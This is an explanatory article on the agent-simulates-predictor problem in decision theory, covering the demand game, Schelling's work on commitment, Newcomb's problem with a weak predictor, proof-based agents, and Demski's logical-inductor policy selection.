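# The agent-simulates-predictor problem and the bargaining weakness of the stronger computer

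## Two players, one of whom can compute the other's move

The agent-simulates-predictor problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. It concerns two agents of unequal computing power. The stronger one can work out exactly what the weaker one will do, and in some games this ability makes it earn less. Gary Drescher, a member of a small mailing list on decision theory, proposed the problem in April 2010 as a story about a predictor and two boxes, which gave it its name. The stronger agent can have the same disadvantage in bargaining, as simple arithmetic shows. The economist Thomas Schelling had described something very similar in bargaining in the 1950s.

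### The demand game

Two players play a demand game in which each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives its own number in dollars. If they add up to more, both get nothing.

Suppose first that neither player can compute the other's move. A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does; against a 3, it is 7. Any two numbers that add up to exactly 10 are best responses to each other, so 5 and 5 is a stable outcome, and so is 9 and 1. The pair 10 and 10 is also stable, even though both players get nothing, because no reply to a 10 earns anything. The payoffs alone do not determine which of these outcomes occurs. People mostly choose an even split. When Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, put a $100 version to an informal sample, 36 of 40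 respondents claimed $50, and two others claimed $49 and $49.99.

Suppose one player, the stronger agent, can *simulate* the other, the weaker agent. This means that it runs or derives the weaker agent's decision procedure and so learns which number the weaker agent will write. If the stronger agent always gives its best response, its behaviour fits in a table.

| Weaker agent's demand | Best response | Stronger agent receives | Weaker agent receives |
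| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | $10 | $0 |
| 1 | 9 | $9 | $1 |
| 2 | 8 | $8 | $2 |
| 3 | 7 | $7 | $3 |
| 4 | 6 | $6 | $4 |
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 6 | 4 | $4 | $6 |
| 7 | 3 | $3 | $7 |
| 8 | 2 | $2 | $8 |
| 9 | 1 | $1 | $9 |
| 10 | any number | $0 | $10 if the reply is 0, otherwise $0 |

If the weaker agent demands *w*, where *w* is between 0 and 9, the stronger agent's only best response is to demand 10 − *w*. A lower demand would get it less, and a higher one would get it nothing. The weaker agent therefore gets whatever it demands, up to 9.

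A demand of 10 is different. Nothing the stronger agent writes can earn it anything, so it is indifferent among all eleven replies, and only a reply of 0 lets the weaker agent collect. If the stronger agent picks among the eleven at random, the weaker agent can expect 10/11 of a dollar, about 91 cents. For 10 to beat 9, the weaker agent would have to be more than 90 percent sure that the tie will break its way. The dollar that a demand of 9 leaves over gives the stronger agent a reason to go along. (With demands in cents, $9.99 would do the same job, and the stronger agent would get a penny.)

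The stronger agent could refuse by writing 2 against a 9, which would cost it $1 and the weaker agent $9. A weaker agent that expected this reply would not write 9. But an agent that always best-responds never gives up the dollar, so a weaker agent that knows this can safely write 9.

Game theorists call the player who chooses first the *leader*, and the player who chooses after learning that choice the *follower*. The weaker agent is the leader here because it chooses its number knowing only the rule by which the stronger agent replies, whereas the stronger agent chooses knowing the weaker agent's number. This is true even if both write at the same moment, or if the stronger agent relies on its simulation and finishes first. Following is a disadvantage in the demand game because the best reply to a high demand is a low one, but in other games it can help (in rock-paper-scissors the follower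 wins every round).

### The human who writes 9

The usual version of this game comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal definition of "the best available decision", and they used the game to challenge one candidate, a version of updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory chooses a whole *policy*, a rule that specifies an action for each possible observation. In most other theories, the agent observes first and then chooses an action.

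In the story, a human plays against a machine that runs on this theory and can fully simulate the human. The human knows little about how the theory works but has heard that the machine is a very powerful predictor. So the human reasons that writing 9 is safe, because the machine will foresee it and answer with a 1. The human writes 9, and the machine foresees this and writes 1.

Choosing whole policies does not stop the machine from going along. The version that Soares and Fallenstein examined searches for proofs of what each policy would earn, starting from the best payoffs and working down. Because the machine can simulate the human, it can prove that the human writes 9. Given that fact, writing 1 provably earns $1 and any larger number provably earns nothing. The machine treats the human's number as a settled fact and does not take into account that the human's choice depends on what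 kind of machine it is.

Soares and Fallenstein call the result uncomfortable. They write that the human's inability to predict the machine works almost like an "epistemic high ground", and it seems unsatisfactory to them that more predictive power can harm an agent. Their example is a thought experiment about an idealised algorithm that needs unlimited computing time, so it is not evidence of how any machine in use would play. It does show that a procedure can look well designed, find every proof it needs, and still get only a tenth of the pot.

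Extra computing power can hurt its owner, even though the owner is free not to use it. Leaving it unused helps only if the weaker agent knows that it will stay unused. Suppose the machine skips the simulation and writes 5. The human has heard that the machine is a powerful predictor and has still written 9, so both get nothing.

### Three conditions

Demanding 9 works for the weaker agent under three conditions: the stronger agent foresees the demand, the stronger agent best-responds to it, and the weaker agent knows both.

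A predictor can be exploited even if it is only somewhat better than a coin flip. The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* and the discussion under it reduce the total to 3, which leaves a choice between asking for 1 and asking for 2. (Readers noted that this smaller game resembles Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, more than the Prisoner's Dilemma.) Asking for 1 earns $1 for certain. If the other player predicts correctly with probability *p*, asking for 2 earns 2*p* dollars on average, so it is the better choice when *p* is above one half. In the full game, asking for 9 earns 9*p* dollars on average, compared with $5 from an even split, assuming that a wrong prediction leads to a clash and that a demand of 5 is safe. Asking for 9 is therefore better when *p* is above 5/9, or about 56 percent.

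The stronger agent chooses by best response, but the agent or its surroundings can change that. Schelling mentions an old English law that made it a serious crime to buy off the pirates along the coast. The law makes paying a worse reply, so pirates who know about it have less reason to come, though it looks cruel to a victim who may be better off paying once they have arrived.

Foresight is an advantage to the stronger agent unless the weaker agent knows about it and asks for more as a result. Against someone who doesn't know that the other player can predict, the stronger agent always claims exactly what is left. It gets $5 when the other player asks for $5, and $7 when the other player asks for $3. Schelling made the same point when he wrote that being "manifestly rational" is not always an advantage in a conflict, least of all for someone who cannot conceal it.

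Some participants in the forum discussion objected that the human must also be a perfect predictor, since the human correctly foresees the 1. The reply was that reasoning from a general description of what a program does is different from running it. The human only needs to know that the machine predicts well and replies in its own interest, and can learn this from the machine's reputation.

An agent is *legible* to the extent that others can predict its actions easily and reliably. Both players in the demand game are legible. The stronger agent can simulate the weaker one to learn what number it will demand, and the weaker agent knows the stronger one's rule for replying by reputation. The stronger agent loses money because the weaker agent knows this rule.

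### Computing power, information and commitment

"Stronger" here refers only to computing power, the capacity to derive consequences from the information an agent already has, for instance by running another agent's program. Agents can also differ in their ability to make a *commitment*, a choice fixed in advance that its maker will not revise, whatever the other agent does. The 9-and-1 story does not separate computing power, information and the ability to commit, but they can vary independently.

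Schelling's parachute problem involves information and almost no computing. Two people land at different points on the same map, have to meet quickly, and dislike walking. In one variant, only one of them knew where the other was, and each knew how much the other knew. In Schelling's informal questionnaire, for which he gives no counts, most of the uninformed people stayed where they were and virtually all of the informed people walked the whole way. This matches the pattern in the demand game, because the person who could adjust did all the adjusting. It is also possible for one player to have more computing power while the other has more knowledge. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* has a case in which one program can search through more proofs while the other starts from stronger axioms.

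*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the standard example of commitment. A buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He can therefore truthfully say that he won't pay $17,000, and the seller has to choose between accepting $16,000 and keeping the house.

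Schelling pointed out several ways this could go wrong. The seller might pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If the seller cannot see the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. If both sides can bind themselves and have to bargain by post, their letters may cross, leaving each side bound to a price that the other can no longer accept.

The stronger agent's ability to simulate its opponent benefits the opponent, which doesn't have to prove what it will do. The buyer, by contrast, needs a certified bet to show the seller what he will do. Participants in the same forum discussion disagreed about whether the human who writes 9 has thereby committed to anything. One held that writing a number is just making a move. Another held that the human's reasoning, which works out the best strategy against a perfect predictor, serves the same purpose as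 a binding commitment, since both narrow what the other player thinks the human might do. The payoffs in the table are the same whoever is right, but the distinction would matter to a stronger agent trying to avoid yielding, because someone who has only reasoned their way to 9 might write 5 on hearing that this particular machine refuses to yield, while someone truly committed to 9 would not.

However, a commitment can deter the other side only if that side learns of it. Schelling noted that in a race to commit, the advantage may go to the side that cannot receive messages, provided the other side knows this, because the other side's commitments cannot deter it. A weaker agent that cannot simulate its opponent is partly in that position. The stronger agent may resolve to refuse every demand above 5, but the human cannot learn this by examining the agent's program and must rely on its reputation.

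### From Schelling to the forums

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, Schelling traces his idea of commitment to graduate school, when he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years around foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work, and published it in the 1956 essay that became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He argues there that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself, so that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". He also writes that intelligence and skill in debate are not universal advantages in bargaining and are often disadvantages.

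Decision theorists came to the problem while looking for a rule of choice that an ideal reasoner could follow and testing candidates on puzzles about prediction. Drescher distilled his own problem from earlier examples based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, which he credited to Wei Dai and others. *Example decision theory problem* (Slepnev 2011) brought Drescher's problem from the mailing list to the forum LessWrong and included a formal version. Soares and Fallenstein cite that post for the demand game, although its main subject is Drescher's story of a predictor weaker than the agent it predicts. A later post, *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that give way to any commitments they have already learned of.

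The forums added to Schelling's account the idea that one side can be a program that the other side can read or run. His bargainers had to work to bind themselves and to prove that they had done so. In the demand game, the weaker agent gets much the same result because it is simple and the stronger agent can read it. This raises a question Schelling did not need to ask, because nobody was designing his negotiators. If other agents will be able to work out, at least roughly, how an agent chooses, should its designer make it better at foreseeing and answering their moves, or give it a plain rule that they can read but cannot exploit? The answer depends on how far the stronger agent's loss extends beyond this game, and on whether it persists when play is repeated, reading is imperfect, or the stronger agent sometimes refuses to give way.

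## A thought experiment and its proof: Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor

Drescher's story of a predictor and two boxes adapts Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. The computer scientist Aaronson describes the usual set-up in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*. A predictor puts two closed boxes on a table. The small box holds $1,000, and the large box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the large box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The predictor has already forecast this choice, and it put the million in the large box only if it expected the player to one-box. It has played hundreds of times and has never been wrong.

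| | Large box full | Large box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player takes the large box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that doing so pays $1,000 more whatever the large box holds, and nothing the player does now will change what it holds. The argument for taking only the large box is that, with a perfect predictor, one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. One-boxers can also do better with an imperfect predictor. If it is right with probability *p*, one-boxers average 1,000,000*p* dollars and two-boxers average 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*), so one-boxers do better whenever *p* is above 0.5005. *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) traces the conflict to an unstated assumption. Each recommendation depends on a different Bayes net (a diagram of which uncertain quantities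 depend on which) to connect the choice with the prediction.

*Causal decision theory* rates an action by what the action itself would cause, so, as in the first argument, it recommends two-boxing. Soares and Fallenstein describe it as the modern academic standard, but they consider Newcomb's problem and its relatives evidence against it. Their example is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a causal decision theorist thinks its copy will cooperate with probability *p*, it expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting. It therefore defects whatever *p* is. Its copy does the same, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got if both had cooperated.

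Updateless decision theory (UDT), the policy-choosing theory from the demand game, avoids this. It evaluates each policy by how an agent with that policy would fare. An ordinary Newcomb predictor rewards the policy of one-boxing, so a UDT agent one-boxes. Drescher's version, however, is a problem for UDT.

### The agent runs the predictor

In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is too weak to run the agent and relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent, which follows UDT, is strong enough to run the predictor from start to finish.

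So the agent runs the predictor and learns what is in the large box. If the box is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing, so the agent takes both in either case. In the ordinary problem, UDT one-boxes because the prediction would have been different had the agent's policy been different. Here the agent has derived the prediction from the predictor's workings, so it gives that prediction a probability of 1 whatever it supposes about its own choice.

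The predictor can foresee this without a simulation. If it knows that the agent follows UDT and will work out the prediction, it can go through the reasoning of the last paragraph without knowing any other details. It concludes that the agent will two-box and leaves the large box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent gets $1,000. A much simpler program that always took only the large box would have earned a million, because the predictor could have foreseen that just as easily.

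One objection in the forum discussions was that this predictor might as well be a rock, since its output doesn't depend on what the agent decides. Drescher agreed that there is no dependence in UDT's sense, although a different kind of agent would have found different contents in the box. He thought it was still an open question whether UDT's sense of dependence is the right one for making decisions, and that applying UDT was not enough to settle it.

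Running the predictor gives the agent the same information as looking through a glass box. Drescher used glass boxes in his book *Good and Real*, where the predictor works out what the player would do on seeing the million and puts it there only if the player would then one-box. Without such a rule, a contrary player could falsify any forecast by taking both boxes on seeing the million and only the large box on seeing it empty. Drescher doesn't say in his later story what the weak predictor does with such a player, or with one whose choice it cannot work out, so the formal models had to specify this.

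### An agent that searches for proofs

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes an agent precisely enough to prove theorems about it. The world is a program that returns a payoff, and the agent is a smaller program inside it that returns 1 for one-boxing or 2 for two-boxing. The agent has the source code of both programs. It searches through proofs, up to some maximum length, for theorems of the form "if the agent returns *A*, then the world returns *U*". When the search ends, it returns the *A* that goes with the largest *U* it found.

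In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the world program fills the large box by calling the agent itself. It is then easy to prove that returning 1 leads to $1,000,000 and that returning 2 leads to $1,000, so the agent returns 1.

The agent is deterministic, so it returns only one of the two numbers, and any theorem about what happens if it returns the other has a false premise. In logic a false premise implies anything. For an agent that returns 1, the sentence "if the agent returns 2, the world returns ten billion dollars" is therefore true. But if the agent found a proof of that sentence, it would return 2, the world would return $1,000, and the agent would have proved a falsehood from its axioms. As long as the axioms imply only true statements, no such proof exists. The agent's reasoning about the action it won't take stays sensible because it cannot prove in advance that it won't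 take it. A reader commenting on Slepnev's post concluded that "decision making is all about lack of logical transparency".

Slepnev warned that the method works when an agent reasons about itself but fails when it reasons about another agent in the same way. In Drescher's problem, the world program calls a predictor that is a separate program from the agent. The agent can still do well if it can prove that the predictor's output matches its own, but it does badly if it simply computes that output.

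In Slepnev's 2011 formal version of Drescher's problem, the agent can use all proofs up to some length *M*. The predictor can use only proofs up to a much smaller length *N*, but it has an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent. The predictor can then reason as follows. The agent has time to trace the predictor's run, so it will prove that the large box holds some amount *X*, and therefore that one-boxing pays *X* and two-boxing pays *X* + 1,000. To one-box anyway, the agent would need a second proof that one-boxing pays some larger amount, but a consistent system can't prove two different payoffs for the action the agent actually takes. The predictor concludes that the agent will two-box, and leaves the large box empty.

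### LaVictoire's two cases

The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire later compared a case where the agent succeeds with one where it fails. His programs reason in two systems. *Peano arithmetic* (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. *ZFC*, the standard set of axioms for set theory, is much stronger. It proves that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves about numbers is true. PA cannot prove its own consistency or that of ZFC.

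A lemma connects proofs in ZFC to proofs in PA. Suppose a program returns 1 or 2, and ZFC has a short proof that it stops within *N* steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof, of length roughly log *N*, that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1. The "if" direction holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound. The other direction holds because, if the program does return 1, PA can prove it by writing out the whole run step by step. The written-out run may be enormous, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists. A program with ZFC and little time can therefore establish what a program with PA and unlimited time would find, without repeating the search.

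In the first case, the agent has ZFC and limited time, and the predictor has PA and unlimited time. The predictor goes through the proofs of PA until it finds one that the agent one-boxes or one that the agent two-boxes, and fills or empties the large box to match. If it could find neither, it would leave the box empty. The agent goes through all ZFC proofs of length up to *N* several times. On the first pass it looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, on the next for $1,000,000, then for $1,000, then for $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, and two-boxes if it finds none. For large enough *N*, things go like this:

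1. The agent's program stops, so the lemma applies to it. ZFC has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does.
2. The predictor fills the box exactly when PA proves that the agent one-boxes. So ZFC proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and that two-boxing leads to $1,000.
3. The agent's first pass finds nothing. A proof that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000 would make the agent two-box, and ZFC would then prove two different payoffs for the same run. If ZFC is consistent, that can't happen, and the same goes for any other inflated promise.
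4. On the second pass the agent finds the proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and it one-boxes.
5. PA can prove this by writing out the agent's run. The predictor finds the proof and puts the million in the box.

In the second case, the tools are swapped, so the predictor has ZFC and a limit of *N*, while the agent has PA and no limit. Because a search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end, this agent needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether a computation will ever finish.

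The lemma applies to the predictor's program: ZFC has a short proof that PA can establish whichever prediction the predictor makes. If it predicts one-boxing, PA proves that the large box is full, and so that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. The agent finds this on its first pass and two-boxes. If it predicts two-boxing, PA proves that the large box is empty. The agent's first two passes find nothing, because otherwise PA would have proved a falsehood about the action the agent went on to take. On the third pass the agent finds that two-boxing leads to $1,000 and two-boxes. The agent therefore two-boxes either way, and this argument is short enough for the predictor to find within its limit, so the predictor leaves the large box empty.

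| | Agent's search | Predictor's search | Agent takes | Agent gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First case | ZFC, proofs up to length *N* | PA, no limit | large box only | $1,000,000 |
| Second case | PA, no limit | ZFC, proofs up to length *N* | both boxes | $1,000 |

Neither side is stronger in every respect. The side with PA can search further, while the side with ZFC can prove general facts about the other side that the other side cannot prove about it. In the first case, the agent has no time to trace the predictor, so it can rely only on the theorem that the predictor will be right, which makes one-boxing look good. In the second case, the agent has time to trace the predictor and learns a plain fact about the box.

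The result also holds without the limit *N*. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which LaVictoire wrote up from an idea of Jessica Taylor's, removes the limit and gives both sides oracles. The side with ZFC gets an ordinary halting oracle. The other side gets a more powerful one, which can also answer questions about programs that use ordinary halting oracles. That side reasons in PA plus every true statement of the form "for all *n*, such-and-such holds", where a program can check each *n*. The lemma and both cases still hold. A version in which both searches have limits, one far higher than the other, is closest to real computers but has messier proofs.

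These theorems make Drescher's story rigorous for one kind of agent, which takes whichever action has the highest provable payoff. They don't rule out that an agent with the same computing power could get the million by choosing in some other way.

### Does the agent have a reason to trust the predictor?

In the second case the agent reasons in PA, which cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. As far as the agent can prove, the predictor may be working from contradictory axioms, so its forecasts may be worthless. Newcomb's problem normally assumes that the player knows how good the predictor is. Without that knowledge, an agent may be right to take both boxes, in which case there is no puzzle.

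Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, studies a player who believes the predictor reasons correctly from all the player's data and possibly more. Hoang proves that even for this player, whether one-boxing is best depends on what the player expects the additional data to be.

But missing trust does not explain the second case, because supplying it changes nothing.

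An agent with an unlimited proof search still gets only $1,000 whatever true axioms we add to PA, even one stating that ZFC is sound. The agent can still trace the predictor's run. If the trace ends with a full box, the agent proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If it ends with an empty box, no true theorem about the action the agent takes can guarantee more than $1,000, and the agent again takes both. The predictor proves only true statements, so it can never prove that this agent one-boxes, and it never fills the box.

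An agent that had both the trace and a proof that the predictor is right about it would have a worse problem, because it could prove what it was about to do. Every statement of the form "if I take the other action, then..." would have a provably false premise, so the agent could prove that the other action leads to $1,001,000. It would take that action, making the prediction wrong. So no set of true axioms can give this kind of agent both the trace and the proof. The problem comes from the agent's ability to trace the predictor and its habit of acting on whatever the trace shows.

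### Is the problem fair?

No decision procedure can do well on every possible problem. A problem might punish every agent except those that choose the alphabetically first option. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address such cases in their paper on *functional decision theory*, a close relative of UDT that considers what would follow from each possible output of the agent's decision procedure. They call a problem fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to the agent's choice.

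Leong, in *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, doubts that Drescher's version is fair. The predictor can only follow an agent whose reasoning is simple enough, so the payoff depends on the agent's algorithm as well as its choice. With LaVictoire's second predictor, for example, an agent that one-boxes for a reason that takes a few lines to prove gets $1,000,000, while an agent that one-boxes after a calculation so complicated that no proof of length *N* reveals the outcome gets nothing.

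So the problem looks unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's test. It is less unfair than the alphabetical kind, because the predictor uses the agent's method only to forecast its choice. One participant in the discussion had defined three classes of problem that are fair to UDT (single-player games drawn as trees, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in the logic of provability) but had found no such class for ordinary programs, and agreed that Drescher's problem did not seem fair in spirit. Another thought that a long series of such problems would be fair, because the predictor could learn from past cases what the agent tends to do, whatever its code.

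Others asked what the label was for, and one of them pointed out that Drescher's problem captures something about real bargaining and that a decision theory might handle it well without doing worse on other problems. If so, there is no reason to exclude it by definition. Leong's first intuition was that doing well here would mean doing badly on other problems. The reply was that an agent could first work out what kind of problem it faces and then apply whichever theory suits it. That would help only if the weak predictor could follow this first step too, so the agent would have to keep the step short and finish it before starting the long simulation.

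The unfairness objection does limit what Drescher's problem can show about UDT, which its designers built for problems where only the policy matters. But it doesn't remove the problem for someone building an agent that others will try to predict, because those predictors will have limited computing power and will find some agents easier to predict than others.

### Is the problem just rewarding irrationality?

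Many causal decision theorists would say that the agent did nothing wrong. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls it standard lore that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. One of his examples is Newcomb's problem with glass boxes. Someone who can see into both boxes is sure to get $1,000 more by taking both, so that is the rational choice, even though nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million. Drescher's agent is in the same position because it has in effect looked inside.

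Schwarz's sharpest case is blackmail. A person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face such a situation again. Under functional decision theory, the person should not pay, because people who don't pay are less likely to attract blackmailers. Schwarz finds this insane, because the blackmail has already happened and the person can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

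Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case that supports the opposite conclusion. A researcher can predict the behavior of an AI system that trades stocks, and has written a computer virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million. The researcher will release the virus only if quite sure that the system would pay $100 million to stop it. A system that follows causal decision theory would pay once the virus was out, so the researcher would release it against such a system but not against one that would refuse.

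Schwarz can accept all of this. He replies that "doing better" has two meanings. Among agents who already face the demand, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, known refusers may do better because they face fewer demands, and Schwarz agrees that an engineer choosing a decision rule for an agent should take this into account. He adds that the right choice depends on the environment, which could just as well punish followers of functional decision theory. He also doubts that the theory is well defined. It requires working out what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output that it doesn't give, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Slepnev's agent avoids this difficulty only as long as it cannot prove what it will do.

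Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants. Someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying will refuse the blackmailer, and the refusal is rational under causal decision theory. Similarly, in Drescher's problem, an agent that would give up more than $1,000 to avoid taking the small box would one-box whatever its simulation showed, and the predictor could prove this in a few lines and fill the large box. Schwarz sees no need to build in such a preference, because he thinks situations like Newcomb's practically never arise in a world like ours. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, noting that an AI system could face a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who might predict it with 90 percent accuracy.

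The causal decision theorist may be right that two-boxing is rational for an agent that has already run the simulation, but the agent still leaves with only $1,000. How much this loss matters to a designer depends largely on how often other parties will act on predictions of the agent's behavior.

### How the loss differs from the one in the demand game

In both puzzles the stronger agent derives what the other side has done and gives its best response. In the demand game, however, the weaker agent collects what the stronger one gives up. Drescher's predictor has no stake in the outcome. It leaves the box empty because it correctly predicts that the agent will take both boxes, and nobody collects the $999,000 that the agent misses out on.

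In the demand game, the stronger agent does worse because it predictably gives in. In Drescher's problem, the agent would gain by being predictable as a one-boxer, but it cannot become one while it waits for the simulation's result and then acts on it. Hiding its reasoning would not help, since LaVictoire's predictor leaves the box empty whenever it can prove nothing.

Firmness is also less risky here than in the demand game. An agent that always takes only the large box, whatever it has computed, gets the million if the predictor can prove it will do so. In the demand game, a human who has not heard of a machine's policy of refusing every demand above 5 may still write 9.

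## Decision theories that choose before they finish computing

Drescher's agent could have won the million if it had decided to take one box before its simulation finished. Formal versions of updateless decision theory give it no way to do this. Forum readers discussing Slepnev's proof model of the problem attributed this to the lack of any concept of "stop thinking" in these versions. The agent goes through every proof it has time for and then acts on everything it has found.

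One reader doubted that this should matter, because a UDT agent follows the policy that looked best beforehand and so ought to take only the large box even after finding it empty. The reply was that the agent never finds a proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to expect one-boxing. This predictor can follow only a short computation, and the agent doesn't know that its own decision will come from a short one. Vladimir Nesov, another forum participant, suggested that the agent could decide quickly, using a small fraction of its resources, so that the predictor might be able to work out what it will do. At the time nobody had a general rule for doing this.

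### Setting aside what one has computed

A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows what such a rule would have to do. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) uses a version in which someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, you can choose to pay them $100 and get nothing in return. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads.

Once you have seen heads, paying gains you nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average (half of $1,000 minus half of $100), and refusing is worth nothing. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best before the observation, so it pays. An *updateful* agent decides again after seeing heads, and refuses.

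The same game works with a mathematical fact instead of a coin. For example, the trillionth digit of pi could count as heads if it is even and tails if it is odd. The digit is fixed, and an agent with enough computing time can find it. Until then, the agent considers even and odd equally likely, so the policy of paying is again worth $450. An agent that is updateless about logical facts sticks to the policy that looked best before it did the computation.

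The contents of Drescher's large box are a logical fact in this sense, because they follow from the predictor's program just as the digit follows from the definition of pi. So the agent should choose its policy as if it had not yet worked them out. But it can't set aside everything it has worked out, or it would not understand the rules of the game. It needs a state of partial ignorance in which it has sensible beliefs about predictors but has not yet simulated this one.

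### Demski's algorithm

A *logical inductor* provides states of this kind. It is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a betting market in which simple programs trade claims that pay out if a given sentence is true, and a claim's price serves as the sentence's probability. Programs that detect patterns make money and gain influence over prices, so a price can become reasonable long before the sentence is proved or disproved.

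The decision theorist Abram Demski built a decision procedure on this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). Suppose the agent can afford *n* steps of computation, and let *f*(*n*) be a much smaller number, such as the logarithm of *n*. The agent then does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for *f*(*n*) steps.
2. Using these early beliefs, it estimates what it would earn under each available policy. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's final beliefs as input and returns an action.
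3. It chooses the policy with the highest estimate.
4. It goes on running the inductor up to step *n*.
5. It feeds the final beliefs into the chosen policy and takes the action that comes out.

The agent chooses the policy *p* that maximises E(*U* | policy = *p*), where *U* is its payoff and the expectation is based on its beliefs at step *f*(*n*). It then takes the action *p*(beliefs at step *n*).

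The agent learns everything it can in *n* steps, and the early choice of policy limits only how it uses that knowledge. In an ordinary problem, the best policy may well be to take whichever action looks best under its final beliefs, but in the digit-of-pi problem it is to pay when the digit is even.

On rare occasions the agent picks a policy at random, because it would otherwise never correct a mistaken belief about a policy it doesn't use. The list of policies also has to grow slowly as *n* increases. If it grew too fast, the highest estimate would usually belong to a policy that the inductor had overrated.

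The early choice also helps with Schwarz's objection that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. At step *f*(*n*) the agent has not yet worked out which policy it will choose, so when it supposes that it chooses some other policy, it isn't supposing something it knows to be false. Demski concedes that the answers depend on how early the agent asks, and that there is no special reason to treat any one stage as the correct one.

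### When the agent takes one box

Against a weak predictor, the result depends on the order of three events. Suppose the agent can run for a million steps and the predictor for 10,000, and the agent chooses its policy at step 1,000. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

The predictor has the agent's program. It can't run all million steps, but it can run the first 10,000, during which the agent chooses its policy. The remaining 990,000 steps can't change that choice.

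At step 1,000, the agent has not yet computed the prediction. If its beliefs are sensible by then, it expects the predictor to forecast well. It therefore expects about $1,000,000 if its policy is "take only the large box" and about $1,000 if its policy is "take both". It chooses the first policy, and the predictor finds this out and fills the large box. By the last step, the agent has run the predictor and knows that the million is there, but its policy doesn't depend on this information, so it doesn't take the extra $1,000.

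The predictor must also be able to work out the policy's output in time. An agent that settles at step 1,000 on the policy "do whatever my final beliefs recommend" has chosen just as early, but it two-boxes and finds the box empty.

In Demski's version, the predictor uses probabilities instead of proofs, which can slightly change the agent's best strategy. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 percent confident of one-boxing, the agent does best to one-box with a probability just above 95 percent. It then gets the million every time and the $1,000 in the small box almost 5 percent of the time, which adds about $50 on average. If instead the predictor puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, an agent that one-boxes with probability *q* averages 1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) dollars, so it does best to one-box every time.

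The difference in axioms between LaVictoire's agent and predictor also stops mattering, leaving only the difference in computing time, because a logical inductor with enough time learns to assign high probability to the results of stronger proof systems.

### Too late and too early

If the same agent instead chooses its policy at step 20,000, it has had time to run the predictor. It therefore treats the contents of the large box as settled when it compares policies, and calculates that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. The predictor can't compute that far, but it can learn from similar cases that agents of this kind take both boxes, so it leaves the large box empty.

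Some agents know too much from the start to choose the best policy. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if the creator can predict that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. If its early beliefs leave open whether it exists, planting is the best policy. If it can already infer from its axioms or its senses that it exists, it sees no benefit in planting.

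Choosing at step 3 would avoid all this but leave the agent with nearly arbitrary beliefs. It might not have noticed that predictors tend to be right, and it would be stuck with whatever policy it picked. Stuart Armstrong, commenting on Demski's post, asked whether the agent could look for muggings and predictors at the very start and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise them.

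A slower-growing *f* leaves more facts uncomputed when the agent chooses, so it handles more problems of this kind. But the agent then needs longer to reach sensible policies and has to take crazier possibilities seriously in the meantime. Demski has no principle for choosing *f* and calls the method a "dirty trick", although one that solves more problems at once than any other he knew of.

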